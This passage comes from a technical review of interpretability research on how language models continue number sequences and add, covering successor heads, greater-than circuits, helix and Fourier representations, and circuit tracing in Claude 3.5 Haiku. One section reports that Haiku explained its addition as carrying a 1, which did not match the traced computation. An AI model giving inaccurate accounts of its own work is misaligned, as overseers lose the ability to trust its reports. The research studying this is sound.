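| Head 1.5 | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
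| Head 4.4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| Head 7.11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| Head 9.1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

The two figures for head 9.1 on numerals differ widely. Lan and colleagues suggest this is because the full model has backup routes for numerals, which the pruning had removed. The headline figure of 35% therefore greatly overstates how much GPT-2 Small depends on head 9.1 for "1, 2, 3".

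The role of head 0.1 is unclear. Earlier work identified it as a head that detects repeated tokens, and Lan and colleagues think it responds to the repetitive sentences in their prompts. But all three tasks use the same sentences, and removing the head from the whole model reduces performance by 92% on number words and only 5% on numerals. The head therefore probably does something else for number words as well.

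MLP 9 matters more than any attention head across the three tasks taken together. The main text reports a loss of more than 90% when it is removed, but the supporting appendix table gives 71% for numerals and 84% for both number words and months. Removing MLP 0 causes a comparable loss of 63% for numerals, 96% for number words and 85% for months, perhaps because later layers rely on it as a second embedding.

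Lan and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the answer first appears. The logit lens converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer to token scores as if that layer were the last. The table gives the top token at the end of the prompt for three examples.

| After | Four people "born in" 2 to 5 | seven eight nine ten | May June July August |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 6 | 5 | thousand | September |
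| MLP 7 | 3 | thousand | December |
| MLP 8 | 5 | nine | August |
| MLP 9 | 6 | eleven | September |
| MLP 11 | 6 | eleven | September |

With numerals, the top token changed from the last member of the sequence to the next one between MLP 8 and MLP 9 in 1,531 of the 1,536 prompts. The same change occurred in 97% of prompts with months and 91% with number words. In one exception, "six seven eight nine", the top token after MLP 9 is the numeral 10, and the word "ten" becomes the top token only at MLP 11. Here the model seems to compute the next number before its written form.

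Lan and colleagues conclude that MLP 9 does most of the incrementing, and that head 9.1 may only reinforce the answer or serve as a backup. The logit lens can't quite establish this, because layer 9's attention heads run between MLP 8 and MLP 9, so head 9.1 has also written its output by the second reading. The ablation results do support the larger role for MLP 9, at least for numerals. But removing MLP 9 would be just as damaging if it were instead converting head 9.1's output into a usable form.

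There is a hint of this with months. Given "August", head 9.1 promotes "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September", yet removing it lowers the score on months by 44%. One explanation is that the head passes on a position in the order and MLP 9, which comes next, turns it into the name of a month. This is a guess that these experiments didn't test.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, discovered heads like 9.1 independently at about the same time. They didn't begin with sequences. They asked what a head would do if it attended to a single token, which they could calculate from the weights:

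$$\text{scores} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

$W_E$ turns the token $t$ into its embedding, and the first MLP processes it. The head's own matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes when it reads from $t$'s position. $W_U$ converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $t$ is "Monday" and "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day, the head passes the test for that token.

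The test covered the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, words like "first" and "second", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. A successor head is one that passes the test for more than half of these tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, a model from a public research series, head 12.0 has the highest score, eight times that of the next head.

Models with such heads range from 31 million to 12 billion parameters and include members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. The heads are common, but GPT-2 Large has none by this test. Lan and colleagues applied a looser test to head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small, counting a success if the next number was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The head succeeded for 87% of the numbers from 1 to 97, compared with an average of about 3% for the model's heads.

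#### Features for the last digit

To see whether a head that maps "Monday" to "Tuesday" and 3 to 4 uses something more general than a list of pairs, Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on its input, the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B. They then identified the feature that mattered most for incrementing each number. Numbers ending in the same digit tended to share this top feature. For example, 3, 13 and 23 tended to share one feature, and 4, 14 and 24 another. Within each group of numbers with the same last digit, an average of 58.5% had the group's most common top feature.

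They call these the "mod 10" features, after the remainder on division by 10, and write them $f_0$ to $f_9$. The feature $f_2$ appears in 2, 32 and 172, and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". When they fed the successor head $f_2$ alone, the head promoted numbers ending in 3.

To check that the autoencoder hadn't created this pattern, they trained a linear probe to predict the last digit from the model's representations of numerals, then applied it unchanged to words and Roman numerals. It was right for 94 of 102 items. Of the eight failures, three were days, two were months and three were Roman numerals. Probes for remainders on division by other numbers did worse outside numerals. The probe for division by 7 got none of the seven days right, and the probe for division by 12 got eight of the twelve months right, compared with ten for the last-digit probe. The model evidently represents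 months using the same base-10 structure it uses for numbers.

The most direct test altered the features. If "fifth" contains $f_5$, then

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{"fifth"}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

should act like "seventh", where $k$ is chosen to match the strength of the original feature. The successor head should then promote "eighth", and it does. When the new digit was higher than the old one, the edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

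Edits to a lower digit mostly failed. Changing the 5 in 35 to a 3 should make the head output 34, but the result tends to be about ten too high. This happens because successor heads favour larger values in general, not only the next one, and the mod 10 features don't account for this preference. The edits also failed for days and letters, although the same head can increment some of them. So the head uses these features, but its input must also contain other numerical information.

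Gould and colleagues also tried to separate an item's position in its list from the kind of list it belongs to. They learned a projection for each, so that they could, for example, combine the position of VIII with the "month" part of January to get August. This worked for all the Roman numerals up to XII except I, V and X, which the model treats as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. But when they passed these combinations through the successor head, only 12.5% led to the correct next item. The projections recover which item a combination stands for, but they don't cleanly separate everything the head responds to.

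### Why a successor head isn't enough

A successor head that attends to a 3 promotes 4, whether the 3 comes from "1, 2, 3", "9, 6, 3" or a sentence about three cats. Other parts of the model have to detect that the text is counting upwards, find the latest number and direct the head's attention to it. The formula that Gould and colleagues used leaves this out, because it assumes that the head is already attending to the right token.

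The heads that Lan and colleagues found earlier in GPT-2 Small could supply the missing information. Head 4.4 distinguishes ordered members from scrambled ones, and head 7.11 passes this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 and MLP 9 receive it. The two accounts fit together well on how the model finds the number, but they differ on how it produces the next one. Gould and colleagues attribute that step to the head, while Lan and colleagues attribute it mostly to the MLP after it. Both could be right, because Gould and colleagues studied Pythia-1.4B most closely and Lan and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small.

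In ordinary text, Pythia-1.4B's successor head does more than increment. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages from its training data and looked for places where the head improved the prediction. Incrementing accounted for the largest share of the improvement, about 38%. The head also helped to complete acronyms, such as "AP" for "access points", and raised the probability of items that come later in a sequence but not immediately next, such as "third" after "first". In each of 64 passages with numbered lists or citations, though, it contributed more than any other head to predicting the correct next label.

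### The same heads in Llama 2

Lan and colleagues repeated their search on Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used plain sequences of four items, without surrounding sentences, and limited the numerals to 1 through 9 because Llama 2 splits 10 into two tokens. Three heads stood out. Head 5.25 attends to members that are in order, as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 Small. Head 20.17 attends to the latest member and behaves like a successor head. The role of the third, 16.0, is unclear. Removing 20.17 from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

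Each circuit contained roughly 80 to 90 heads. To see what else depended on these heads, Lan and colleagues set all the heads in a circuit to zero and tested the model on prompts it had previously got right. For comparison, they also zeroed 100 random heads, averaging the results over 50 random choices. The table shows the percentage of the 50 prompts of each type that the model then got wrong. The sequences in this test had three terms.

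| Prompts | Numerals heads | Number-word heads | Months heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Counting in twos | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Counting in threes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Counting in hundreds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
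| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

Attention heads selected using only months were also necessary for counting in hundreds. Lan and colleagues infer that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits.

But the random heads are a rather weak control for that claim. The circuit heads were found by searching for heads that matter, while most random heads matter little for any task. A better comparison would zero 86 heads that matter for an unrelated task, such as grammar, and check whether the model can still count. The table also doesn't show whether the model could still do anything else well without its counting heads. One anecdote suggests that it could still write lists of a sort. When asked for the months of the year, the model without its months heads began "1. January 2. February 2. February 3. March" and then failed to keep the months in order. With 86 random heads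 removed instead, it kept them in order in 47 of 50 trials.

Lan and colleagues also removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. This broke 37% of the answers to 43 questions about which month it will be after a given number of months, compared with 13% when they removed three random heads. On 41 questions about dates some days ahead, it broke 24%, compared with 9%. These effects are smaller but more specific, since removing three heads out of 1,024 is less likely to damage the model generally. By contrast, the model could usually still do plain counting until about 40 to 80 of the circuit's heads were removed, which again suggests that there are backups.

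The tests also included a few Spanish prompts. For "uno dos tres", removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 was enough to stop the model from continuing the sequence. For "seis siete ocho", the model kept continuing until a larger group of heads was removed. With so few examples, it is hard to conclude more than that the heads aren't specific to English.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a related task in which the model has to produce a larger number, but not a specific one. They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about wars and other events, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable. The model gave the acceptable endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than the others.

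Hanna and colleagues found the circuit using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves other connections unchanged. They replaced the starting year with one ending in 01. A component that promotes years after 32 will then promote years after 01, which makes the model's predictions worse.

The circuit has two stages. Several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 read the starting year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison, and MLPs 9, 10 and 11 directly raise the scores of later years. No single neuron can do this, because each neuron always raises and lowers the scores of the same years, and only the strength of the effect varies. But the combined output of ten neurons in MLP 10 roughly matches "greater than 32" when the starting year is 32 and "greater than 60" when it is 60.

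When only this circuit received the real starting year and everything else received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When the circuit received 01 and everything else received the real year, the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones, by 36.6 percentage points. This test is stricter than removing components one at a time because it shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient as well as necessary.

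Head 9.1 and MLP 9 belong to both this circuit and Lan's. That would make sense if both tasks involve finding the latest number and favouring larger ones, and it fits the preference for larger values that Gould and colleagues found in successor heads. But GPT-2 Small also uses this circuit's components when a prompt gives the year an event ended and asks when it started, and it wrongly predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic, and they can't rule out that the MLPs store a lookup table of which years come after which.

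GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing a later year also works on some lists of years. For 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679 and then a year in the 1700s, it recovered 67.8% of the model's performance, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads. But on 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, where the next year should be 1705, the model spread its predictions about evenly on both sides of 03 and used entirely different heads and MLPs.

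### Tests on newer models

Lan and colleagues found the counting circuit in models that were small or are now old, using prompts with steps of one, at most four terms and no number above 12. They also looked briefly at decreasing sequences and the alphabet in GPT-2 Small, and found circuits that differed from the counting circuits more than they overlapped with them. Their work is best read as a starting point, and others have since reused the prompts. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), for example, uses them to study how circuits change when a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

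*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) is a less encouraging follow-up. Xu tested three models with about a billion active parameters (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE) on 118 short sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, and each model got between 76% and 81% right. Xu then removed the five heads in each model that most resembled successor heads, judging by whether they attended to the current item.

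In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, whereas removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 58. In Pythia 1B, the same two removals lowered accuracy by 38 and 28 points. In OLMo, removing the five candidates lowered accuracy by 81 points, to zero, but all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58 points on average. Xu concludes that models with the same ability can rely on different kinds of heads, so researchers have to find the circuit separately in each model.

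The models may lack successor heads, but these results don't show it, because Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by what they write. Xu's method clearly failed in Pythia 1B, where the top candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token. A model can't identify a sequence from its last item alone, so it isn't surprising that previous-token heads are important.

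The idea that months and numbers share a mechanism has held up better. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and its internal number scale has periods such as 10 and 100, but not 12. The researchers could therefore move activity from a plain addition prompt into a question about months and predict the effect. Lan and colleagues had speculated that models convert months to numbers and back. The decimal scale also agrees with Gould's finding that a probe for last digits works better on months than a probe for twelfths.

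*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a circuit located in advance to predict whether a model will solve an individual problem when the format changes. It cites the overlap Lan found between digits and Spanish number words as its closest precedent.

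## How does a language model add the step to the last number?

Successor heads increase a number by one, so they don't help a model continue a list that starts at 36 and rises by 59. The model has to add 59 to 36 to get 95, then add 59 to 95 to get 154. Several groups have studied how language models add, mostly with prompts like "36+59=", which supply both numbers. In a list, the model has to work out the step before adding it, so these studies cover only the addition.

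### Adding on a set of clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model represents a number $a$ by the number itself plus its position on several circles. They write the hidden state as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ maps these nine quantities into the model's much longer hidden state. Each cosine and sine pair acts like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6, 36 and 96 all share one position. As $a$ grows, the hands go round while the first coordinate rises steadily, so the numbers trace out a kind of helix.

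Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The school formulas for this are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

With $\alpha = 2\pi a/T$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/T$, they turn the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock method, a name from earlier work on tiny transformers.

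On the circle with period 10, each number is 36° past the one before. That puts 36 at 216° (cosine −0.809, sine −0.588) and 59 at 324° (cosine 0.809, sine −0.588). The formulas give

$$\cos = (-0.809)(0.809) - (-0.588)(-0.588) = -1$$
$$\sin = (-0.588)(0.809) + (-0.809)(-0.588) = 0$$

This is the point at 180°, where the numbers ending in 5 are. The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
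|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so the model would have to read it almost exactly to get the last two digits from it alone. An error of 7° would turn 95 into 93 or 97. The circle with period 10 tolerates much larger errors and gives the last digit. If the rough size is 93 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because 85 and 105 are further from 93. The number 195 has the same position as 95 on both circles, but the steadily rising coordinate rules it out. This method gives the sum without carrying a 1.

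### Evidence for the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. They also split the variation in GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 360 into waves with different periods. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people count in base 10, so that choice rests to some extent on an assumption.

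They then used activation patching to check whether the model uses the helix. They ran the model with a different number in place of $a$, then replaced that number's hidden state with the nine-term approximation of the hidden state for $a$. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state. An approximation using the nine directions that capture the most variation raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't work merely because it can fit anything. Removing the helix from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.

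The helix works less well on some other tasks. For subtracting 23, it recovered 7.05 of a possible 7.45. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered only 5.16 of 7.86, less than the nine general directions did. Hidden states must therefore hold information about numbers that the helix leaves out. That missing information may not matter for a list with a constant step, but it could for one with a constant ratio.

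In GPT-J, they traced the computation through four stages:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Only a small part of GPT-J is involved in the addition. Patching 17 of its 448 attention heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when all but 1% of its neurons were fixed at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of the neurons left intact as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the inputs with these sums, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

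The evidence is weakest for the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model takes in helices for $a$ and $b$ and produces a helix for $a+b$, but they couldn't isolate the computation that turns one into the other, so the angle formulas remain a hypothesis. The formulas multiply quantities from $a$ by quantities from $b$. A neuron in GPT-J can only add up its inputs and pass the total through a fixed curve, so the network would have to approximate the products. Even one-layer transformers trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method, known as Pizza. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

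GPT-J already has a coordinate that grows with $a$, but the researchers' preliminary results suggest that this coordinate is too noisy, and that GPT-J would make many more mistakes if it relied on it instead of circles. They compare the coordinate to a slide rule, which is less accurate than working with digits.

All three models read each of these numbers as a single token. Models that split numbers into digits have to combine the digits somehow. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position and confirms their role by intervening on them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studied three-digit sums such as 327+471 in Gemma 2 2B. Just before the model answers, its hidden states cluster by the hundreds digit of the result, and in the deeper layers the clusters lie roughly in a circle. This suggests that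 circular representations also occur in models that split numbers into digits, though a circular layout alone doesn't show that the model adds by rotating.

### Fast waves and slow waves

Researchers found the periodic structure before they found the helix. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of them right, then examined which answers each layer favoured. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers favoured numbers near 108, and one favoured all even numbers. Components that repeat at regular intervals, as the even numbers do, are called Fourier features, after the mathematics for splitting a pattern into waves.

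Slow waves, with long periods, can indicate the rough size of the answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, can indicate its last digit. Zhou and colleagues removed one or the other from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both, and measured accuracy:

| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

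The model's mistakes fit these separate roles. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The two parts of the account predict different errors, so these results are more informative than a fall in accuracy alone.

GPT-J seems to divide the work differently. Its attention heads mostly move numbers to the last position, and its MLPs work out both the size and the last digit. GPT-2-XL's extra training may explain the difference, or the models may just have learned different arrangements.

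The waves are already present in the token embeddings, which the model learns from ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on addition alone, starting from random weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it the embeddings from the text-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. GPT-2-XL reached 94.4% from random weights, but it showed no Fourier features and its wrong answers were often off by one. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models trained on addition from scratch can also develop these features, depending on the tokeniser. It also finds that a simple linear classifier can separate numbers by their remainders in some models but not in others with similar waves.

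Zhou and colleagues also examined mistakes by models whose internals they couldn't inspect. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. These errors are weak evidence that the models add using waves. A model that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the answer would make them, and so would a person who forgets to carry a 1.

### A bag of heuristics

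Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the same kind of computation neuron by neuron and described it very differently. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, plus GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which were also in the helix study. They conclude that these models use many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorising the answers or following a general algorithm.

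Each neuron in an MLP layer responds to some pattern in its input and, when active, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits (output scores) of the numbers in that range. For "226−68=", it raises the logits of 158 and about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to remainders ("the result is even"), to digit patterns, or to the range of one of the two inputs. None of them can pick out the answer alone. As an invented example, suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 90 to 110, another does the same for odd numbers, and a third for multiples of 5. Then 95 and 105 gain 3 and every other number gains less. A fourth neuron that adds 1 for numbers below 100 gives 95 the largest total gain.

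Nikankin and colleagues first found the circuit by patching heads and MLPs. They measured its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average:

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. A circuit that ranks the right answer a close second still scores highly, so this doesn't mean it got 96% of sums right. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score.

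To classify a neuron, the researchers tested every pair of inputs to find which activated it most. They compared these with the pairs that a given rule should cover, such as all sums with a result from 150 to 180. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how strongly each neuron raised the score of the right answer. This procedure labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

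That figure isn't conclusive, because the researchers chose the kinds of rule by looking at the neurons, and a neuron could match any of many ranges and remainders. They acknowledge that the categories reflect what people find easy to recognise. Two ablation experiments provide a better check.

In the first experiment, they switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and by less on other problems. In the second, they started from a single problem, worked out which rules should apply to it, and switched off the best-matching neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels can therefore be used to predict which neurons the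 model needs for a particular sum, which wouldn't be possible with only a list of important neurons.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more rules covering them than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected them to have too few. Together, those rules pushed less strongly toward the right answer, but the difference was too small to explain the failures very well. The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, starting from the first saved version that could do arithmetic well. The same kind of neurons accounted for its accuracy throughout, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

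### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

People rarely write a number sequence as a series of sums, so it matters whether these neurons work only for prompts like "36+59=". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, short word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately and kept only those that appeared in all three groups.

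The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. With only a few hundred shared neurons kept per layer, the model added and subtracted nearly as well as the full model. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, whereas removing equally many random ones had little effect. In these tests, all the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the computation.

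Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, it corrected 80–85%, and copying activity from random neurons corrected almost none.

They infer that the formats share one circuit, which ends up in the wrong state when the model fails. The result supports this for the part of the circuit near the output. But the copied neurons help produce the answer, and they came from a run that had already reached the right one. Copying them could restore that answer even if the two formats computed it quite differently in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show where the failed run went wrong.

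The neurons' labels also often differed between formats. In Llama 3 8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9%. Most neurons had several labels, and the sets overlapped substantially. A neuron can evidently matter for both a word problem and a line of code without following exactly the same rule in each.

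### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced this sum through a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it more widely. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that uses sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and mapped which features feed into which others. Because the substitute is imperfect (even the largest version for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%), they tested the map by changing features in the real model.

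The researchers found two main routes that run in parallel. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, with a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two routes give 95. The researchers call the 6-plus-9 feature a lookup table because it works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

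Such an intermediate step is unavoidable, and *Circuit Tracing* gives a neat argument for this. A feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose one feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, because it detects sums of 5. Its totals must satisfy

$$f(1{+}4) + f(2{+}3) = f(1{+}3) + f(2{+}4)$$

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the left side is positive, at least one total on the right is too, so the feature will also be active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. No feature can detect a sum directly from the two separate numbers. It needs earlier features that have already combined them.

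When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit route failed, but the route for rough size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed "ends in 9" instead, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The evidence that the two routes are separate is stronger, and it agrees with the two kinds of error that Zhou and colleagues produced in GPT-2-XL.

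The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a table of monthly costs: $8,970, $17,940, $26,880, and then an entry starting with 35. The costs rise by roughly nine thousand a month, so continuing the list involves adding 9 to 26. In another text, an academic citation, the model predicts the year of a journal's volume 36 from the year the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the 6-plus-9 feature for a 9-plus-9 feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They report this causal test only for the citation, so the prediction in the table of costs may not have depended on the feature, even though it was active there.

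#### The carried one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The map for the answer in that conversation showed the same two routes as before, with no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no way to report its method.

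The explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it gets the order of the work and the carry wrong. In schoolbook addition, you have to add the units before you can finish the tens. Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum without first working out the last digit, and an estimate of about 92 already includes whatever the units contribute. This is one conversation with one model, but it clearly shows a plausible explanation that doesn't match the computation.

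When a model writes its working before its answer, it can read that working as it produces the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on 100 sums by feeding its written solutions back to it. With the first two-thirds of its working, the model got 19% right, and with all of it 89%. Much of that gain could come from copying, because the full text usually ends with the right answer. The researchers also tried to change the carry inside the model by editing a set of directions trained to represent it and by transferring hidden states between versions of the model. Neither method gave them a simple causal account. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the model has no internal carry.

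### Are heuristics and algorithms rivals?

In all of these accounts, the model combines a rough size with information about remainders, and a small share of the network performs most of the computation. The last-digit features that successor heads use fit the same pattern. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only one part of a more complex mechanism for addition.

Many of the neurons could fit both descriptions. If a neuron's input rises and falls with $a+b$ in a wave of period 10, and the neuron is active only near the peaks, it responds to answers with one particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle with period 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found neurons like this in Llama 3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, fall into groups by the period of their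 waves. Addition stayed accurate when the researchers switched off all the other neurons in the layer, but became much less accurate when they switched off the 28 or reversed their signs.

To this extent, "heuristic" describes what a single neuron contributes and "algorithm" describes what the neurons achieve together. But *Circuit Tracing* also found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves with a few periods can't describe. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a noisy rotation would make errors too, so the errors don't show which account is right. The two accounts should differ more on numbers unlike those in the tests, where a rotation would still work but a rule for one range might not.

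They also differ on how the two numbers become a sum. Most of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to shared addition neurons describe the result, not the inputs, and the argument about sums of 5 shows that such neurons depend on something earlier that has already combined the two numbers. A rotation would handle every pair of digits with one operation, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, 55 in all if order doesn't matter. The model could have learned some of those entries better than others.

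Haiku's 6-plus-9 feature looks like a table entry. But the method that found it describes any computation as a set of separate features, each active on few inputs, so it might split a smooth rotation into pieces that look like table entries. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark started instead with smooth waves, and couldn't find the rotation itself. Both descriptions of this step therefore depend partly on the methods used to produce them.

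## What can be read and altered inside a language model while it extrapolates a series?

A model has to find the step in a list of numbers before it can add it to the last one. Chowdhury and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1-8B finds the step, using lists in which the right step occurs at only one earlier place.

### Lists that repeat their steps

Each list begins with 16 numbers. The steps between them range from −9 to 9, leaving out zero, and no step occurs twice. The list then jumps to a new level and goes through the same steps again in the same order. Llama sees 29 numbers and has to write the 30th. These are parts of one list from the paper, with the second stretch lined up under the first:

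| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | … | 12th | 13th | 14th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 403 | 405 | 400 | … | 411 | 417 | 409 |
| Second stretch | 436 | 438 | 433 | … | 444 | 450 | ? |
| Step from the number before | | +2 | −5 | … | +7 | +6 | −8 |

The list ends with 444 and 450, a step of +6. In the first stretch, a step of −8 came after the +6 step from 411 to 417, so the answer is 450 − 8 = 442.

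No number appears twice in a list, so a model can't copy the answer from earlier in the list. Llama could compute it in two ways, and a correct answer doesn't show which one it used. It could find the step of −8 and add it to 450, as Chowdhury and colleagues propose. It could also add 33 to 409, because every number in the second stretch is 33 higher than its counterpart in the first.

### What an average error of 4.27 means

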